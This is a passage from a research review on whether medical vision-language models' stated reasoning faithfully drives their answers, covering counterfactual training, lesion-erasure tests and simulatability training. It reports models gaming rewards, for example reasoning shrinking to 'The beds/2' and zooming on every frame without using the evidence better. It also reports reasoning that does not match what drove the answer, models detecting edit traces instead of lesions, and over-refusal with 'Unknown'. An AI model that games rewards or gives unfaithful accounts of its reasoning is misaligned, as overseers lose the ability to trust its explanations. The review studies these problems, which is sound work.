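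| Without CRMed | 26.5 | 41.2% |
| Without the special tokens | 29.9 | 51.2% |
| Without reinforcement learning | 27.0 | 63.5% |
| Base model with supervised fine-tuning only | 32.5 | 58.3% |
| Base model with supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation | 35.6 | 78.3% |

Removing CRMed takes away the annotated boxes, the correct chains and the flawed chains together. No version drops only the flawed chains, so the large fall cannot show whether counterfactual material helped. The developers count preference optimisation as part of reinforcement learning, so the fourth and fifth rows seem to describe the same model, but they differ by about 5 points on both measures, in opposite directions.

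A more relevant comparison in the supplement varied the weight of the consistency reward and measured accuracy on medical questions. Accuracy was 73.0% with only the answer reward, 68.7% with only the consistency reward, and 81.2% with the two weighted equally. Rewarding coherent reasoning may therefore help a model answer correctly. However, the answer-only version may have been a weak baseline, because MedVLM-R1 reached 79.1% from the same base model.

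Experienced radiologists also rated MedCausalX's reports higher than those of two other models for location and diagnostic description. These ratings measure quality and plausibility. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports a test like CoT-Mediate, in which Bhowal, Mahanta and their co-authors edit a finding in the reasoning and check whether the answer changes to match.

### Rejecting a description of another film

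Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CheXPO*, used counterfactual text as the rejected response in preference optimisation. They first fine-tuned Phi-3.5 Vision, a small general-purpose VLM, on chest X-ray questions with about 640,000 explanations. GPT-4o wrote the explanations from the known answers and the radiologists' reports. The team then built preference pairs as follows.

1. They ran the model on a small sample of its training questions and collected its wrong answers. Each wrong response became a rejected response, with the reference explanation as the preferred one.
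2. For each failure, they retrieved similar cases, ran the model on those too, and added any new errors.
3. If the model was right about a retrieved case but not confident, they replaced its answer with a wrong one. For anatomy, "left lung opacity" might become "right lung opacity". For abnormality, pneumonia might replace pulmonary oedema. For severity, "severe consolidation" might replace "mild interstitial infiltrates".
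4. They searched the training data for the existing explanation most similar to the altered text and used it as the rejected response.

For our patient, the preferred response would describe oedema, and the rejected one might describe another patient's pneumonia. The model learns that a description of pneumonia is wrong for this film, but it never learns to write "if this were pneumonia, I would expect segmental consolidation".

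These pairs could improve visual grounding, because both responses can be fluent and medically sensible, so the model would need the film to choose between them. But the retrieved explanation may differ in other ways, such as mentioning a structure that the question didn't ask about, and the model could use those differences to choose without the film. Training loss was lower with the counterfactual responses than with the other sampling methods Liang and colleagues used. They interpret this as more effective learning, but it could also mean that the pairs were easier to tell apart.

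The model's accuracy improved on all three types of question that the swaps targeted.

| Questions | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation with 30,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormality | 71.5% | 80.7% |
| Anatomy | 43.9% | 49.4% |
| Severity | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| All types | 73.2% | 79.7% |

The team also compared three ways of choosing preference pairs. Pairs from a uniform sample brought little further benefit beyond about 1,000, while pairs from difficult cases kept helping up to about 10,000. Adding counterfactual responses gave better results at every size and kept helping beyond 10,000 pairs. This supports the full method, but adding those responses also brought in cases that the model had answered correctly with low confidence. The improvement could come from those cases, the altered text, or both.

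CheXPO's explanations cannot have determined the answers they accompany, because each response gives a short answer before the explanation. Liang and colleagues did not test whether the explanations were nonetheless faithful. They scored only whether the short answer exactly matched the reference.

Even so, supervised fine-tuning reached 73.2% accuracy with explanations, compared with 70.0% with short answers alone. Learning to write explanations can therefore change a model's answers even when the explanations play no part in producing them, so better accuracy after training on reasoning is not evidence that the model uses its stated reasoning to reach its answers.

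Liang and colleagues noticed examples in which the model, after supervised fine-tuning, gave the right answer with flawed or inconsistent reasoning. They call for better ways to evaluate explanations.

### Changing one fact in a written case

*MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is the only medical project here that directly compares factual and counterfactual training, and it is text-only. The researchers converted recommendations from clinical guidelines into 2,793 short computer programs. Each program takes facts about a patient and returns the recommended action, so rerunning it with one fact changed gives the counterfactual answer.

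In a factual training question, the model gets all the patient's details and has to recommend what to do. A counterfactual question hides one detail, gives the original recommendation, and changes another detail. The model has to work out the hidden detail, apply the change and predict the new recommendation. GPT-5.4 wrote a reasoning trace for each question based on what the program did. The final sets had 4,963 factual and 5,028 counterfactual questions.

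This method gives correct answers according to the program, but the reasoning can still include unsupported claims. One rule is to act when the number of patients in an intensive care unit reaches three times its usual capacity. If 30 patients don't trigger action, the usual capacity could be 12 or 13. An increase to 36 patients would trigger action if the capacity is 12, but not if it is 13. A reasoning trace might include the conclusion that the capacity is 12, even though the evidence doesn't rule out 13.

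Shen and colleagues checked the 4,623 counterfactual questions in which the hidden detail was a yes-or-no fact. In 1,123 of them (about 24%), both values fitted the original recommendation and led to the same new one. The answers were therefore sound, but the traces presented one value as if the evidence had established it. A counterfactual trace for a radiograph would contain a similar mistake if it ruled out a disease based on an ambiguous finding.

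The team then trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model, in 15 ways using factual questions, counterfactual questions or both. The table shows the main gains over the original model, in percentage points, on case reports (MedCaseReasoning) and medical exam questions (MedQA).

| Training | MedCaseReasoning | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on a mixture | +2.1 | +3.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on factual questions | +6.2 | +3.7 |
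| Reinforcement learning on counterfactual questions | +4.1 | +3.5 |
| Mixed fine-tuning, then factual reinforcement learning | +8.7 | +6.9 |
| Mixed fine-tuning, then counterfactual reinforcement learning | +6.0 | +5.6 |

Supervised fine-tuning on a mix of factual and counterfactual questions worked better than fine-tuning on either kind alone or on one kind after the other. Both sequential orders lowered accuracy on MedCaseReasoning, so exposure to both kinds of data was not enough to produce the benefit. In reinforcement learning, however, counterfactual questions helped less than factual ones, whether training started from the original model or from the one fine-tuned on the mix. The ambiguous hidden details do not directly explain this, because the rewards in this comparison depended only on the format and the final answer.

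The final MedGuideX model therefore combined mixed supervised fine-tuning with factual reinforcement learning. Counterfactual text gave a modest benefit as part of a mixture. All these comparisons measured accuracy, so they do not show which kind of training made the reasoning more faithful.

**Changing a patient's details.** Shen and colleagues also tested the final model, MedGuideX, on 100 new cases from guidelines it had not trained on. They made two versions of each case, each with one detail changed. The recommendation should change in one version and stay the same in the other. Where it should change, MedGuideX gave the right recommendation both before and after the edit in 51 of 100 pairs, compared with 35 for the original model. Where it should stay the same, MedGuideX was right both times in 59 pairs, compared with 47 for the original model.

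These results are better evidence that the model uses the patient's details than accuracy on fixed cases is. However, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote both the cases and the reference answers. Direct QA, the other trained model in the test, was trained on the same mixture of factual and counterfactual questions, but its training answers came from a language model reading the guideline instead of from the programs. The test therefore does not isolate the effect of counterfactual training.

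Two language models also judged whether the written reasoning used the decisive facts and the right rule to reach the correct action. The last column below is the share of responses that passed divided by the share with the right action. Each cell has one figure per judge.

| Model | Right action | Right action with supporting reasoning | Share of right actions with supporting reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
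| Qwen3.5-9B | 58.7% | 51.8% / 50.2% | 88% / 86% |
| Direct QA | 64.3% | 55.3% / 55.7% | 86% / 87% |
| MedGuideX | 68.3% | 58.9% / 60.1% | 86% / 88% |

Training produced more correct actions with sound reasoning, but mostly because it produced more correct actions overall. The share of correct actions that had sound reasoning hardly changed. A medical expert agreed with 47 of 50 sampled verdicts from one of the judges, so the scores probably measure reasonably well whether the reasoning supports the action, but they don't measure whether the model used that reasoning.

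Physicians also preferred MedGuideX's explanations to GPT-5.0's for "evidence faithfulness", by 17 judgements to 3 with 20 ties. In that study, the term meant keeping to the facts of the case. The researchers had selected cases that favoured MedGuideX's explanations, so the result is weak evidence about typical cases.

Shen and colleagues added a reward for reasoning that a language model judged consistent with the guidelines. The reward lowered average accuracy on four benchmarks from 58.9% to 56.2%, whereas the consistency reward in MedCausalX raised accuracy. The two systems differ in too many ways to tell why the results conflict, but the conflict is a reason not to expect such rewards to improve diagnosis reliably.

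### Paired images as examples in a prompt

The general-domain precedent for this work is *Learning Chain of Counterfactual Thought for Bias-Robust Vision-Language Reasoning* (Zhang, Jiang and Zhao, 2024), which aims to reduce VLMs' reliance on prior knowledge about a picture's subject. In one example, a VLM correctly counted three members of a musical trio in a photograph. When the researchers replaced one member with a child, it still answered three, although only two members remained.

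Their dataset, CoBRa, pairs original pictures with edited ones and gives the reasoning steps for both. For the picture of three adults, the steps are to find the people, keep the adults and count them, which gives three for the original and two for the edited version. CoBRa has 44,604 pairs for training and 10,000 for testing.

Chain of Counterfactual Thought trains a separate small model, not the VLM, to predict the reasoning steps for a new question. The VLM receives those steps in its prompt, along with 24 worked examples from original and edited pictures. Because the reasoning comes from another model, the method cannot show whether a VLM would explain its own answers faithfully.

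Zhang and colleagues also ran their method with examples from GQA, which has no edited pictures. On MMMU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning about images, LLaVA-1.5 scored 37.4 without the method, 37.6 with the GQA examples and 42.1 with CoBRa. This is an early sign that counterfactual examples can help more than ordinary ones, although the two datasets differ in other ways too. GPT-4V, the stronger model, gained little, scoring 56.8, 56.9 and 57.4 under the same three conditions.

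Increasing the number of examples from 4 to 24 raised accuracy from 68.5% to 76.4% on original pictures and from 27.1% to 38.3% on edited ones. The gap between them narrowed only from 41.4 to 38.1 points.

### Which links the studies tested

Only the two older text-only studies changed the reasoning to test its effect on the answer. In the table, "findings" means the facts stated in the reasoning.

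| Study | What the researchers measured | Image → findings | Findings → answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (text only) | Accuracy, how well rationales predict answers, effect of correcting rationales | No image | Tested |
| Paul and colleagues (text only) | Accuracy, how well rationales predict answers, effect of replacing the reasoning | No image | Tested |
| *When Models Learn to Ask Why* | Accuracy, hallucination, location of findings, quality of reports | Checked for correctness, without changing the image | Not tested |
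| Liang and colleagues | Accuracy of the short answer | Not tested | Not tested, and the answer comes first |
| Shen and colleagues (text only) | Accuracy, response to changed patient details, quality of reasoning | No image | Not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues | Accuracy on original and edited images | Not tested separately from the answer | Not tested |

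## Results from models trained on altered images

Developers can alter the image instead of writing about another diagnosis. They remove or replace the evidence in a scan, keep the question the same, and train the model to give a different answer or decline to answer.

Training on altered images can discourage shortcuts that training on written traces does not. If a developer erases every sign of oedema from a film but leaves the scanner's marker from the earlier example, the original and altered films have the same marker but opposite answers. A model that relies on the marker will therefore get one of them wrong.

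Training on altered images can make a model's answer depend more on the image, but a model can learn to do this without writing any reasoning. Four projects from 2026 have tried this training. None of them edited a model's reasoning to see if the answer changed, so whether the answer depends on the stated findings remains untested.

### Erasing a lesion from the image

In November 2026, Gurram and colleagues tested whether a model's answer about a lesion depends on the part of the image that shows it. They used colonoscopy images, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound, MRI and CT scans on which experts had outlined a lesion. Each case had three matched views.

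- **Original:** the unedited image, with the lesion.
- **Erased:** an inpainting program called LaMa filled in the outlined area and a five-pixel margin around it.
- **Control edit:** LaMa filled in an area of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion alone.

Every view came with the same yes-or-no question, such as "Is there a polyp in this image?" The main test had 219 cases with a lesion, plus 288 unedited images without one. The main measure was the evidence sensitivity gap (ESG):

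ESG = Pr(denied | erased) − Pr(denied | control edit)

A model "denies" a lesion if it answers that the finding is absent or declines to decide. A model scores zero if it always gives the same answer or if it answers "absent" whenever it detects editing. A model that denies 90% of erased lesions and 15% of intact ones scores 0.75.

The team tested nine commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The models answered correctly on 83% to 89% of the images with an intact lesion, but they still reported the finding on 41% to 62% of the images with the lesion erased. Their ESG ranged from 0.27 to 0.47.

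When the researchers replaced the whole image with plain grey, none of the nine models reported a finding, and all asked for a better image. The wording of the question alone therefore did not produce the false reports. A blank-image test would have made all nine models look well grounded, even though their answers often stayed the same after the researchers removed the lesion.

A radiologist and a gastroenterologist, who did not know which images the team had edited, still saw the finding in 16 of the 36 images it had been erased from. On the other 20, which they judged free of the finding, the nine models reported it 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%). Leftover evidence therefore does not fully explain why the models kept reporting erased findings, although only one specialist read each type of image.

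### Training on erased images

Gurram and colleagues then trained MedScope-4B, a version of the small open model Qwen3.5-4B, on original, erased, control-edited and lesion-free images. MedScope-4B reported the finding on only 9.6% of the erased images in the main test and still answered correctly on 84.9% of the images with an intact lesion. Its ESG was 0.758.

Most of this improvement came from the altered images. After the first of three training stages, models trained on them averaged an ESG of 0.741, compared with 0.279 for models trained without them. Adding enough ordinary lesion-free images to match the share of "absent" answers did not help (0.215).

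The improvement did not carry over to unedited images. The researchers took pairs of frames from the same colonoscopy video, one with a polyp and one without, and asked about a polyp in both. On 103 such pairs, MedScope-4B did no better than the model it started from.

The team planned a comparison in advance to separate the effects of the training images. They trained four models, with or without the altered images (which they call counterfactual views) and with or without unedited pairs of colonoscopy frames. Each model went through only the first training stage, with one random seed. No model answered questions about a video it had trained on. The table reports five measures.

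- **Polyps found:** the share of polyp frames on which the model neither answered "absent" nor declined to decide. A request for a better image counts as finding the polyp.
- **Correct box:** the number of polyp frames, out of 103, on which the model reported a polyp and drew a correct box around it.
- **Polyp-free frames denied:** the share of polyp-free frames on which the model answered "absent" or declined to decide.
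- **False alarms:** the number of polyp-free frames, out of 103, on which the model reported a polyp.
- **Natural ESG:** the share of polyp-free frames denied minus the share of polyp frames denied.

| Training images | Polyps found | Correct box | Polyp-free frames denied | False alarms | Natural ESG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual views and unedited pairs | 62.1% | 48 | 88.3% | 12 | 0.505 |
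| Unedited pairs only | 68.9% | 57 | 87.4% | 13 | 0.563 |
| Counterfactual views only | 35.9% | 33 | 86.4% | 3 | 0.223 |
| Neither | 52.4% | 43 | 68.9% | 27 | 0.214 |

The main planned comparison was between the top two rows. Adding counterfactual views to unedited pairs changed natural ESG by −0.058 (95% confidence interval −0.168 to 0.042). The experiment found no benefit on unedited images, though a small one is still possible.

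Training on counterfactual views alone mainly made the model less likely to report a polyp. False alarms fell from 27 to 3, but the model also found fewer real polyps, so natural ESG barely changed.

The results were very different on the main test's edited images, where ESG was 0.744 after training on both kinds of image, 0.735 after training on counterfactual views only, and 0.260 after training on unedited pairs only. Each kind of training image mostly improved results on tests that used the same kind of image.

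The unedited pairs also had an advantage in this comparison because they came from the same collection of videos as the test frames. A later model, MedScope-4B-N, provides some evidence that they help beyond that collection. It was trained on counterfactual views and unedited images, and it scored a natural ESG of 0.612 at a hospital that had supplied no training images, compared with 0.422 for MedScope-4B. However, the team designed MedScope-4B-N after seeing the earlier results, and it was not clearly better than Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 0.526.

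Almost all of these results concern yes-or-no answers, but in one small test the researchers asked the models to describe any abnormal findings in 36 cases. MedScope-4B reported the lesion in 47% of the original images and in none of the images with the lesion erased. This suggests that its descriptions depended on the image, but its advantage over the commercial models could be due to chance. The test also does not show whether a description influenced any later answer.

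### Rewarding a changed answer after an image swap

Zafar and colleagues swapped whole images instead of erasing part of one. They trained CORAL, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by reinforcement learning. For each training question, they searched for the most similar image whose recorded answer was different, which they call a hard negative. The reward was

r = 1[answer is correct] + 0.5 × 1[answer changes when the hard negative replaces the image]

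where each 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A correct answer earns 1.5 if it changes after the swap and 1 if it stays the same. Reinforcement learning compares a model's attempts with one another, so missing the bonus works as a penalty for an unchanged answer.

The model gets the 0.5 bonus if its answer changes, even if the new answer is wrong. The search also compares the recorded answers of two training items that may have different questions, so swapping the image may not change the correct answer to the question the model receives.

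Zafar and colleagues tested CORAL on 400 items, 100 from each of four sets of medical questions. For the shuffled condition, they cut each image into small patches and rearranged them.

| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | CORAL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with the real image | 56.5% | 63.3% |
| Correct with the shuffled image | 43.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct with no image | 34.5% | 50.8% |
| Same answer for the real and shuffled images | 51.8% | 69.8% |
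| Visual hallucination rate | 14.0% | 6.0% |

Accuracy rose by 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 12.5), and the visual hallucination rate fell by 8.0 points (4.25 to 11.75).

The visual hallucination rate is the share of items that a model gets wrong with the real image and right with the shuffled one. Despite its name, it does not measure invented findings. A model that never changed its answer would score zero, the best possible result. CORAL kept the same answer after shuffling much more often than the original model did, which could explain part of the fall in its rate. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that this greater stability counts against CORAL.

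Accuracy without any image rose by about 16 points, more than accuracy with the real image did. The original model may have been less willing to answer without an image. But we would also expect this increase if CORAL had become better at guessing from the question.

The training images came from three of the four test benchmarks, and Zafar and colleagues list this overlap as a limitation. The largest gain in accuracy, 15 points, was on one of those three, PMC-VQA. On VQA-RAD, the only benchmark that supplied no training images, accuracy rose by 6 points, which could be due to chance, but the visual hallucination rate clearly fell, by 14 points.

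Zafar and colleagues did not train a version of CORAL on the same data without the swap bonus, so they cannot show how much the bonus contributed. Gurram and colleagues added a similar image-swap term to their own training and compared the results with those from equally long training without it. On lesions erased with an unfamiliar editing tool, the term changed ESG by −0.028, with an interval from −0.073 to 0.017.

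CORAL also answers without giving any reasoning first, so its results provide no evidence about whether training on altered images makes stated reasoning more faithful.

### Rewarding "Unknown" when the evidence is missing

In *DeFacto*, Xu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to mark its evidence with boxes around the relevant parts of an image, write a short piece of reasoning and give an answer. The training images include everyday photographs, charts and documents, but no medical images.

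To build the training set, the team had a VLM list the things each question depended on and a detection program locate them in the image. The team then used each question in three conditions.

- **Evidence visible:** the model sees the original image and should give the usual answer.
- **Evidence masked:** a mask covers the relevant regions, and the model should answer "Unknown".
- **Irrelevant regions masked:** a mask covers other parts of the image, and the model should still give the usual answer. This discourages it from answering "Unknown" whenever it sees a mask.

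The total reward was

R = R_answer + λ₁ R_format + λ₂ R_region

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the last two terms.

R_answer rewards the correct answer and penalises "Unknown" when the evidence is visible. When the evidence is masked, R_answer rewards "Unknown" and penalises any other answer. The penalty is largest for the correct answer, because the model could only have guessed it. R_region rewards boxes that overlap the evidence and penalises boxes that overlap irrelevant regions, but it is zero when the evidence is masked. R_format rewards a response with all three parts in the right format. No part of the reward depends on the content of the reasoning.

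Xu and colleagues collected 1,500 questions to measure what they call faithful reasoning, and had people draw boxes around the evidence. On their main score, mean average precision, a model gets credit when its box overlaps the human one closely enough and its answer is correct.

| Version | Mean average precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.7 | 52.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on ordinary images | 0.0 | 53.8% |
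| Supervised fine-tuning with masked images | 2.9 | 57.0% |
| Reinforcement learning without the "Unknown" and region rewards | 20.9 | 56.8% |
| Full DeFacto | 35.5 | 60.8% |

This score measures whether the model marks the right region and gives the right answer. It does not show that the marked region led to the answer, and neither the boxes nor the score tests whether the written reasoning influenced the answer. DeFacto's training also directly rewarded good box placement, so a higher score is unsurprising.

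In a more relevant test, Xu and colleagues masked the evidence that people had marked in the image. DeFacto then answered "Unknown" 64.1% of the time, compared with 46.1% for GRIT, another model that reasons with boxes. When they replaced the whole image, the figures were 61.4% and 46.3%. DeFacto's answers therefore depended on the evidence more often, but it still gave a definite answer in more than a third of cases where the evidence was missing. The comparison is also less even because DeFacto, unlike GRIT, had been rewarded for answering "Unknown".

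The benefit of masked images during supervised fine-tuning is harder to judge. On questions about documents, accuracy was 51.9% after fine-tuning on ordinary images alone and 84.3% after fine-tuning on both ordinary and masked images. But the original model had scored 92.0%, so the masked images mostly offset damage from fine-tuning. The model trained with masked images did worse than the original on five of the six benchmarks in this comparison. Only the full method beat the original on all six.

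### Rewarding answers that depend on the right region

*Evidence-RL* (2026) introduces a method that avoids visible masks by removing regions inside the model. After the model answers a question, the training software replaces the visual tokens for the region that is likely to contain the evidence with the average of neighbouring tokens. It then measures how much less likely the same answer becomes. For a region Ω, this drop is

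s(Ω) = log P(answer | image, question) − log P(answer | image without Ω, question)

The software does the same for three other regions of similar size. The evidence margin compares the drop for the evidence region with the drops for the others:

m = tanh([s(evidence) − mean of s(other)] / [standard deviation of s(other) + ε])

Here ε is a small number that prevents division by zero, and tanh keeps the margin between −1 and 1. If removing the evidence region matters no more than removing the others, the margin is about zero.

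The reward combines the margin with a score for correctness:

R = R_answer × ½[1 + tanh(m / 0.2)] + 0.1m

For an answer with a correctness score of 1, a margin of 0.2 gives a reward of about 0.90, a margin of zero gives 0.50, and a margin of −0.2 gives 0.10. Two correct answers can therefore earn very different rewards, which does not happen when only correctness counts.

The method raised average accuracy across nine general benchmarks by 1.3 to 11.3 points for each of the four models tested. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 73.8% with the method and 61.2% when trained on the same data with a reward for correctness only. Part of that gap arose because the correctness-only training made the model worse, lowering its MMMU score from 66.2% to 36.0%.

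The method may suit medical questions less well, because many of them ask whether something is present. Its reward worked best for counting and was much weaker for presence questions. In 79% of the groups of attempts at presence questions, compared with 24% for counting, every attempt earned the same reward, so the model had nothing to learn from comparing them. When the correct answer to a presence question is "no", there may also be no specific region to remove.

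### Learning to detect the edit

If every erased image in training has the answer "absent", a model can learn to look for traces of editing instead of a lesion. Gurram and colleagues' images contain such traces. A classifier they trained to find them separated control-edited images from unedited ones with an area under the curve of 0.826, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Control edits in the training set reduce this problem. A model trained on erasures but not control edits denied the presence of 43% of 125 intact lesions after an unfamiliar tool edited another part of the image. Adding control edits to the training reduced this rate to 16%.

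The team also tested whether a model from the first training stage gave answers that depended on how much of the lesion remained. It classified 4.2% of lesions as absent after an edit elsewhere in the image, 19.6% when half the lesion was missing, and 86.7% when the whole lesion was missing. When the researchers pasted the lesion back into the erased image, this rate fell to 7.0%. These results suggest that the model's answers depended mostly on the lesion.

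Traces of editing may still have affected MedScope-4B's answers. It reported the finding on 16.2% of the erasures that were hardest for the classifier to detect, compared with 2.8% of the others. The model may not have detected the usual traces in these images, or the edits may have left more of the lesion visible.

### Answering "absent" or "Unknown" too often

MedScope-4B never reported a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) on films with the lesion erased. It also missed every real one, on 48 films in one test and 100 in another. Only 54 of the roughly 7,000 chest X-ray views in its first training stage had a question about pneumothorax, and the answer to 80% of those was "absent". After the team added films from 150 patients with the condition and 150 without it, the model found 53 of the 100 cases and gave 5 false alarms on 100 films without pneumothorax. A model can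 therefore have a low rate of reporting erased lesions because it doesn't report the disease at all.

Training can also make a model ignore valid evidence from outside the image. *Evidence-RL* describes a question about the mass of a cement truck, with 20 tons, 20 pounds and 20 ounces as the options. The image was blank, but general knowledge is enough to answer. The trained model replied that it could not tell from the image. A medical model that responded in the same way might disregard a patient's history of heart failure, which is a legitimate reason to suspect oedema.

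The correct answer also depends on whether the lesion is erased or masked. If an editor fills it with normal tissue, the answer may be "absent". If a mask covers it, nobody can tell what lies behind the mask, so "Unknown" is more appropriate. Neither answer is right if other evidence remains. For the patient with oedema, hiding the septal lines leaves the large heart and the batwing opacities visible, so rewarding "Unknown" would teach the model to ignore them.

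### Changing the answer without improving the explanation

None of these projects rewarded a model for changing its written explanation when the image changed. A model could therefore learn to change its diagnosis from "oedema" to "no oedema" while still writing that it had examined the heart, the lungs and the surrounding fluid. Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing had already found that ordinary VLMs adjust their answers more reliably than their explanations, and training models only on their answers could widen that gap.

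The *Evidence-RL* project also applied the evidence margin to the whole reasoning trace. The reward was an average over tokens, so the model could raise it by leaving out words that did not depend on the evidence region. On counting questions, its reasoning shrank to an average of 3.6 tokens, compared with 49.3 when the margin applied only to the final answer. Asked how many beds were in a picture, the model wrote "The beds/2". Average accuracy was slightly lower than with the answer-only version, even though the training reward was higher.

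Gurram and colleagues had a similar problem when they rewarded a model for zooming in on the lesion, or on the place where it had been, before answering. On 38 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, the model zoomed in on every polyp frame, while a model trained the same way without this reward zoomed in on 24. But both models drew the same number of correct boxes, and the rewarded model's natural ESG was lower, at 0.263 compared with 0.579. This was a small test with one training run, but it shows that a model can appear more careful without using the evidence better.

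An explanation that changes with the image may still not influence the answer, as the earlier tests on driving models suggested. Researchers would still need to edit the reasoning to find out whether it affects the answer.

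## Rewarding explanations that match the model's own behaviour

Developers can also directly reward an explanation for matching the model's own behaviour. They run the model on an input and on a changed version of that input, then reward the explanation of the first answer if it helps an observer predict the second answer. This makes counterfactual simulatability a training target as well as a test. The consistency reward in *When Models Learn to Ask Why*, by contrast, depended only on whether the reasoning steps were consistent with one another.

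No published study appears to have trained a medical VLM this way. The evidence comes from studies of text-only models, general questions about images, and photographs of faces.

### How Counterfactual Simulation Training works

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) train text-only models in five steps, most of which they repeat for up to six rounds.

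1. **Make pairs of questions.** In the first version of the method, they add a cue to a question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and use the question without the cue as the changed input. They train on six cues and keep six others for testing. In the second version, a language model writes a related question, for example by replacing "most" with "least".
2. **Run the model on both questions.** The model answers each cued question once. In the second version, it makes 16 attempts at the original question.
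3. **Score the reasoning.** Another language model, the simulator, reads the reasoning and predicts the answer to the changed question.
4. **Rewrite reasoning that fails.** An untrained copy of the model revises the text, for example to say openly that the cue decided the answer. It has up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
5. **Train on the results.** Training raises the probability of reasoning that passed and lowers the probability of reasoning that failed.

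The simulator score is

F_reasoning = 1[g(x_o, r_o, y_o, x_c) = y_c]

where x_o, r_o and y_o are the original question, reasoning and answer, x_c is the changed question, y_c is the model's actual answer to it, and g is the simulator's prediction. The score is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. A baseline gives the simulator everything except the reasoning:

F_outcome = 1[g(x_o, y_o, x_c) = y_c]

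If F_reasoning is 1 and F_outcome is 0, the reasoning corrected a wrong prediction. If the values are the other way round, the reasoning misled the simulator.

The training loss for one question x is

L = −R log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − λR log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x) + ε)

Here r⁺ is reasoning that passed and y⁺ is its answer, while r⁻ is reasoning that failed and y⁻ is its answer. Hase and Potts set λ to 0.4. The small number ε keeps the logarithm finite. The weight R rises to 5 when the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, so those examples count most.

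For the breathless patient, the paired inputs could be the same film with and without "known heart failure" on the request form. Suppose the model diagnoses oedema with the history and pneumonia without it. Reasoning that cites only septal lines would fail, because it would lead a simulator to predict oedema both times, while reasoning that identifies the history as decisive would pass. The model could keep relying on the history, because the method rewards it for reporting the evidence it uses, not for using better evidence.

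### Results with planted cues

Hase and Potts trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on four sets of two-option questions. The sets covered whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), everyday moral judgements, whether a claim about fairness is reasonable, and law.

They measured how well the simulator detected the influence of a cue with the G-mean:

G-mean = √[recall × (1 − false positive rate)]

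Recall is the share of cue-influenced answers that the simulator identifies. A simulator that never reports influence scores zero, however rare the influence is. One that identifies half the influenced answers with no false alarms scores about 71 on a scale of 0 to 100.

Training raised the G-mean by 31 to 48 points across the four sets. On SNLI, recall rose from 12% to 87%, while false positives stayed below 3%. The baseline without reasoning barely changed, so the gain came from the model's written reasoning and not from a change in its answers.

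In one example, someone ate the last doughnut after their husband had said he was saving it. The user adds that they don't think it was wrong, which changes the model's answer. Before training, the model mentioned the user's view but presented its answer as its own moral judgement. After training, it argued that eating the doughnut was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and gave the same answer as before training. This response would pass RFEval's consistency check because the reasoning explains the change of position.

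Prompting the model to reason faithfully worked much less well than training. For Qwen3-235B, the best prompt described the simulation test in detail and raised the G-mean by 11 points, while training raised it by 36. On cues the model had not trained on, training that included rewriting the failed reasoning reached a G-mean of 81, while reinforcement learning alone levelled off at about 67.

The skill also carried over to medical exam questions. After Hase and Potts trained the smaller gpt-oss-20b on general-knowledge questions with planted cues, its G-mean on MedQA rose from 25 to 72. This is encouraging for hospital use, since a colleague's opinion on a request form resembles a planted cue. But MedQA is text-only, so the experiment didn't test whether a model would report which part of a scan it used.

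Accuracy usually fell by 1 or 2 points, and Hase and Potts suggest that adding a reward for correct answers would prevent this. The training can also change how often the model follows cues. Reasoning is most likely to get the higher weight when a cue has changed the answer, so too large a weight trains the model to follow cues more often. Hase and Potts found that a weight of 5 kept the rate of cue-following roughly constant in large models.

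The results do not show whether the trained reasoning produces the answer. Hase and Potts did not edit the reasoning to see whether the answer would change, and a model could learn to write that it is deferring when its answer is already fixed.

### Results with other changes to the question

When a language model wrote the changed questions, simulator accuracy rose by only about 2 points. Hase and Potts measured the reasoning's contribution by subtracting the accuracy of the baseline without reasoning. This contribution rose from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI and from 1.5 to 3 points on the fairness questions. On the moral and legal questions, the baseline improved too, so the gain came from more predictable answers rather than better reasoning. On MMLU, a broad set of knowledge questions, simulator accuracy fell slightly.

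Training on one version of the method also did not help with the other, so training a model to report a professor's influence does not teach it to explain its behaviour in general.

A further experiment, in which Hase and Potts moved the cue from the original question to the changed one, suggests why. The model had to explain in advance how a cue would affect its answer, but it had no information about which of the six cues would appear, so its explanation relied on a guess. An explanation about a comment in the question does not help a simulator if the changed question contains a professor's opinion instead. Hase and Potts conclude that the method works less well when the model cannot predict what will change.

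This is similar to writing a counterfactual trace, which describes findings that are not on the film. The problem may be easier with a trace, though this is an inference from the text experiments. If the question is whether a film shows oedema or pneumonia, only a few findings separate the two, and a model could learn to say how each would affect its answer. An open question such as "What is wrong with this patient?" gives the model much less indication of which findings matter.

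Small gains in simulator accuracy are also hard to interpret. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested language-model simulators on text classification, using equal numbers of cases that the target model had classified correctly and incorrectly. A simulator that always gave the true label would score 50%. On several datasets, simulators scored above 70% with no explanations and no examples of the target model's behaviour, so they must have correctly predicted at least 40% of its mistakes. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions. Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the target model's errors in such tests.

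Hase and Potts had partly allowed for this. They kept the changed questions on which the simulator and the model disagreed about the right answer, so the simulator could not predict the model's answer just by solving the problem itself. Such questions were hard to find for MMLU, which may be one reason the method failed there.

### Evidence against an answer

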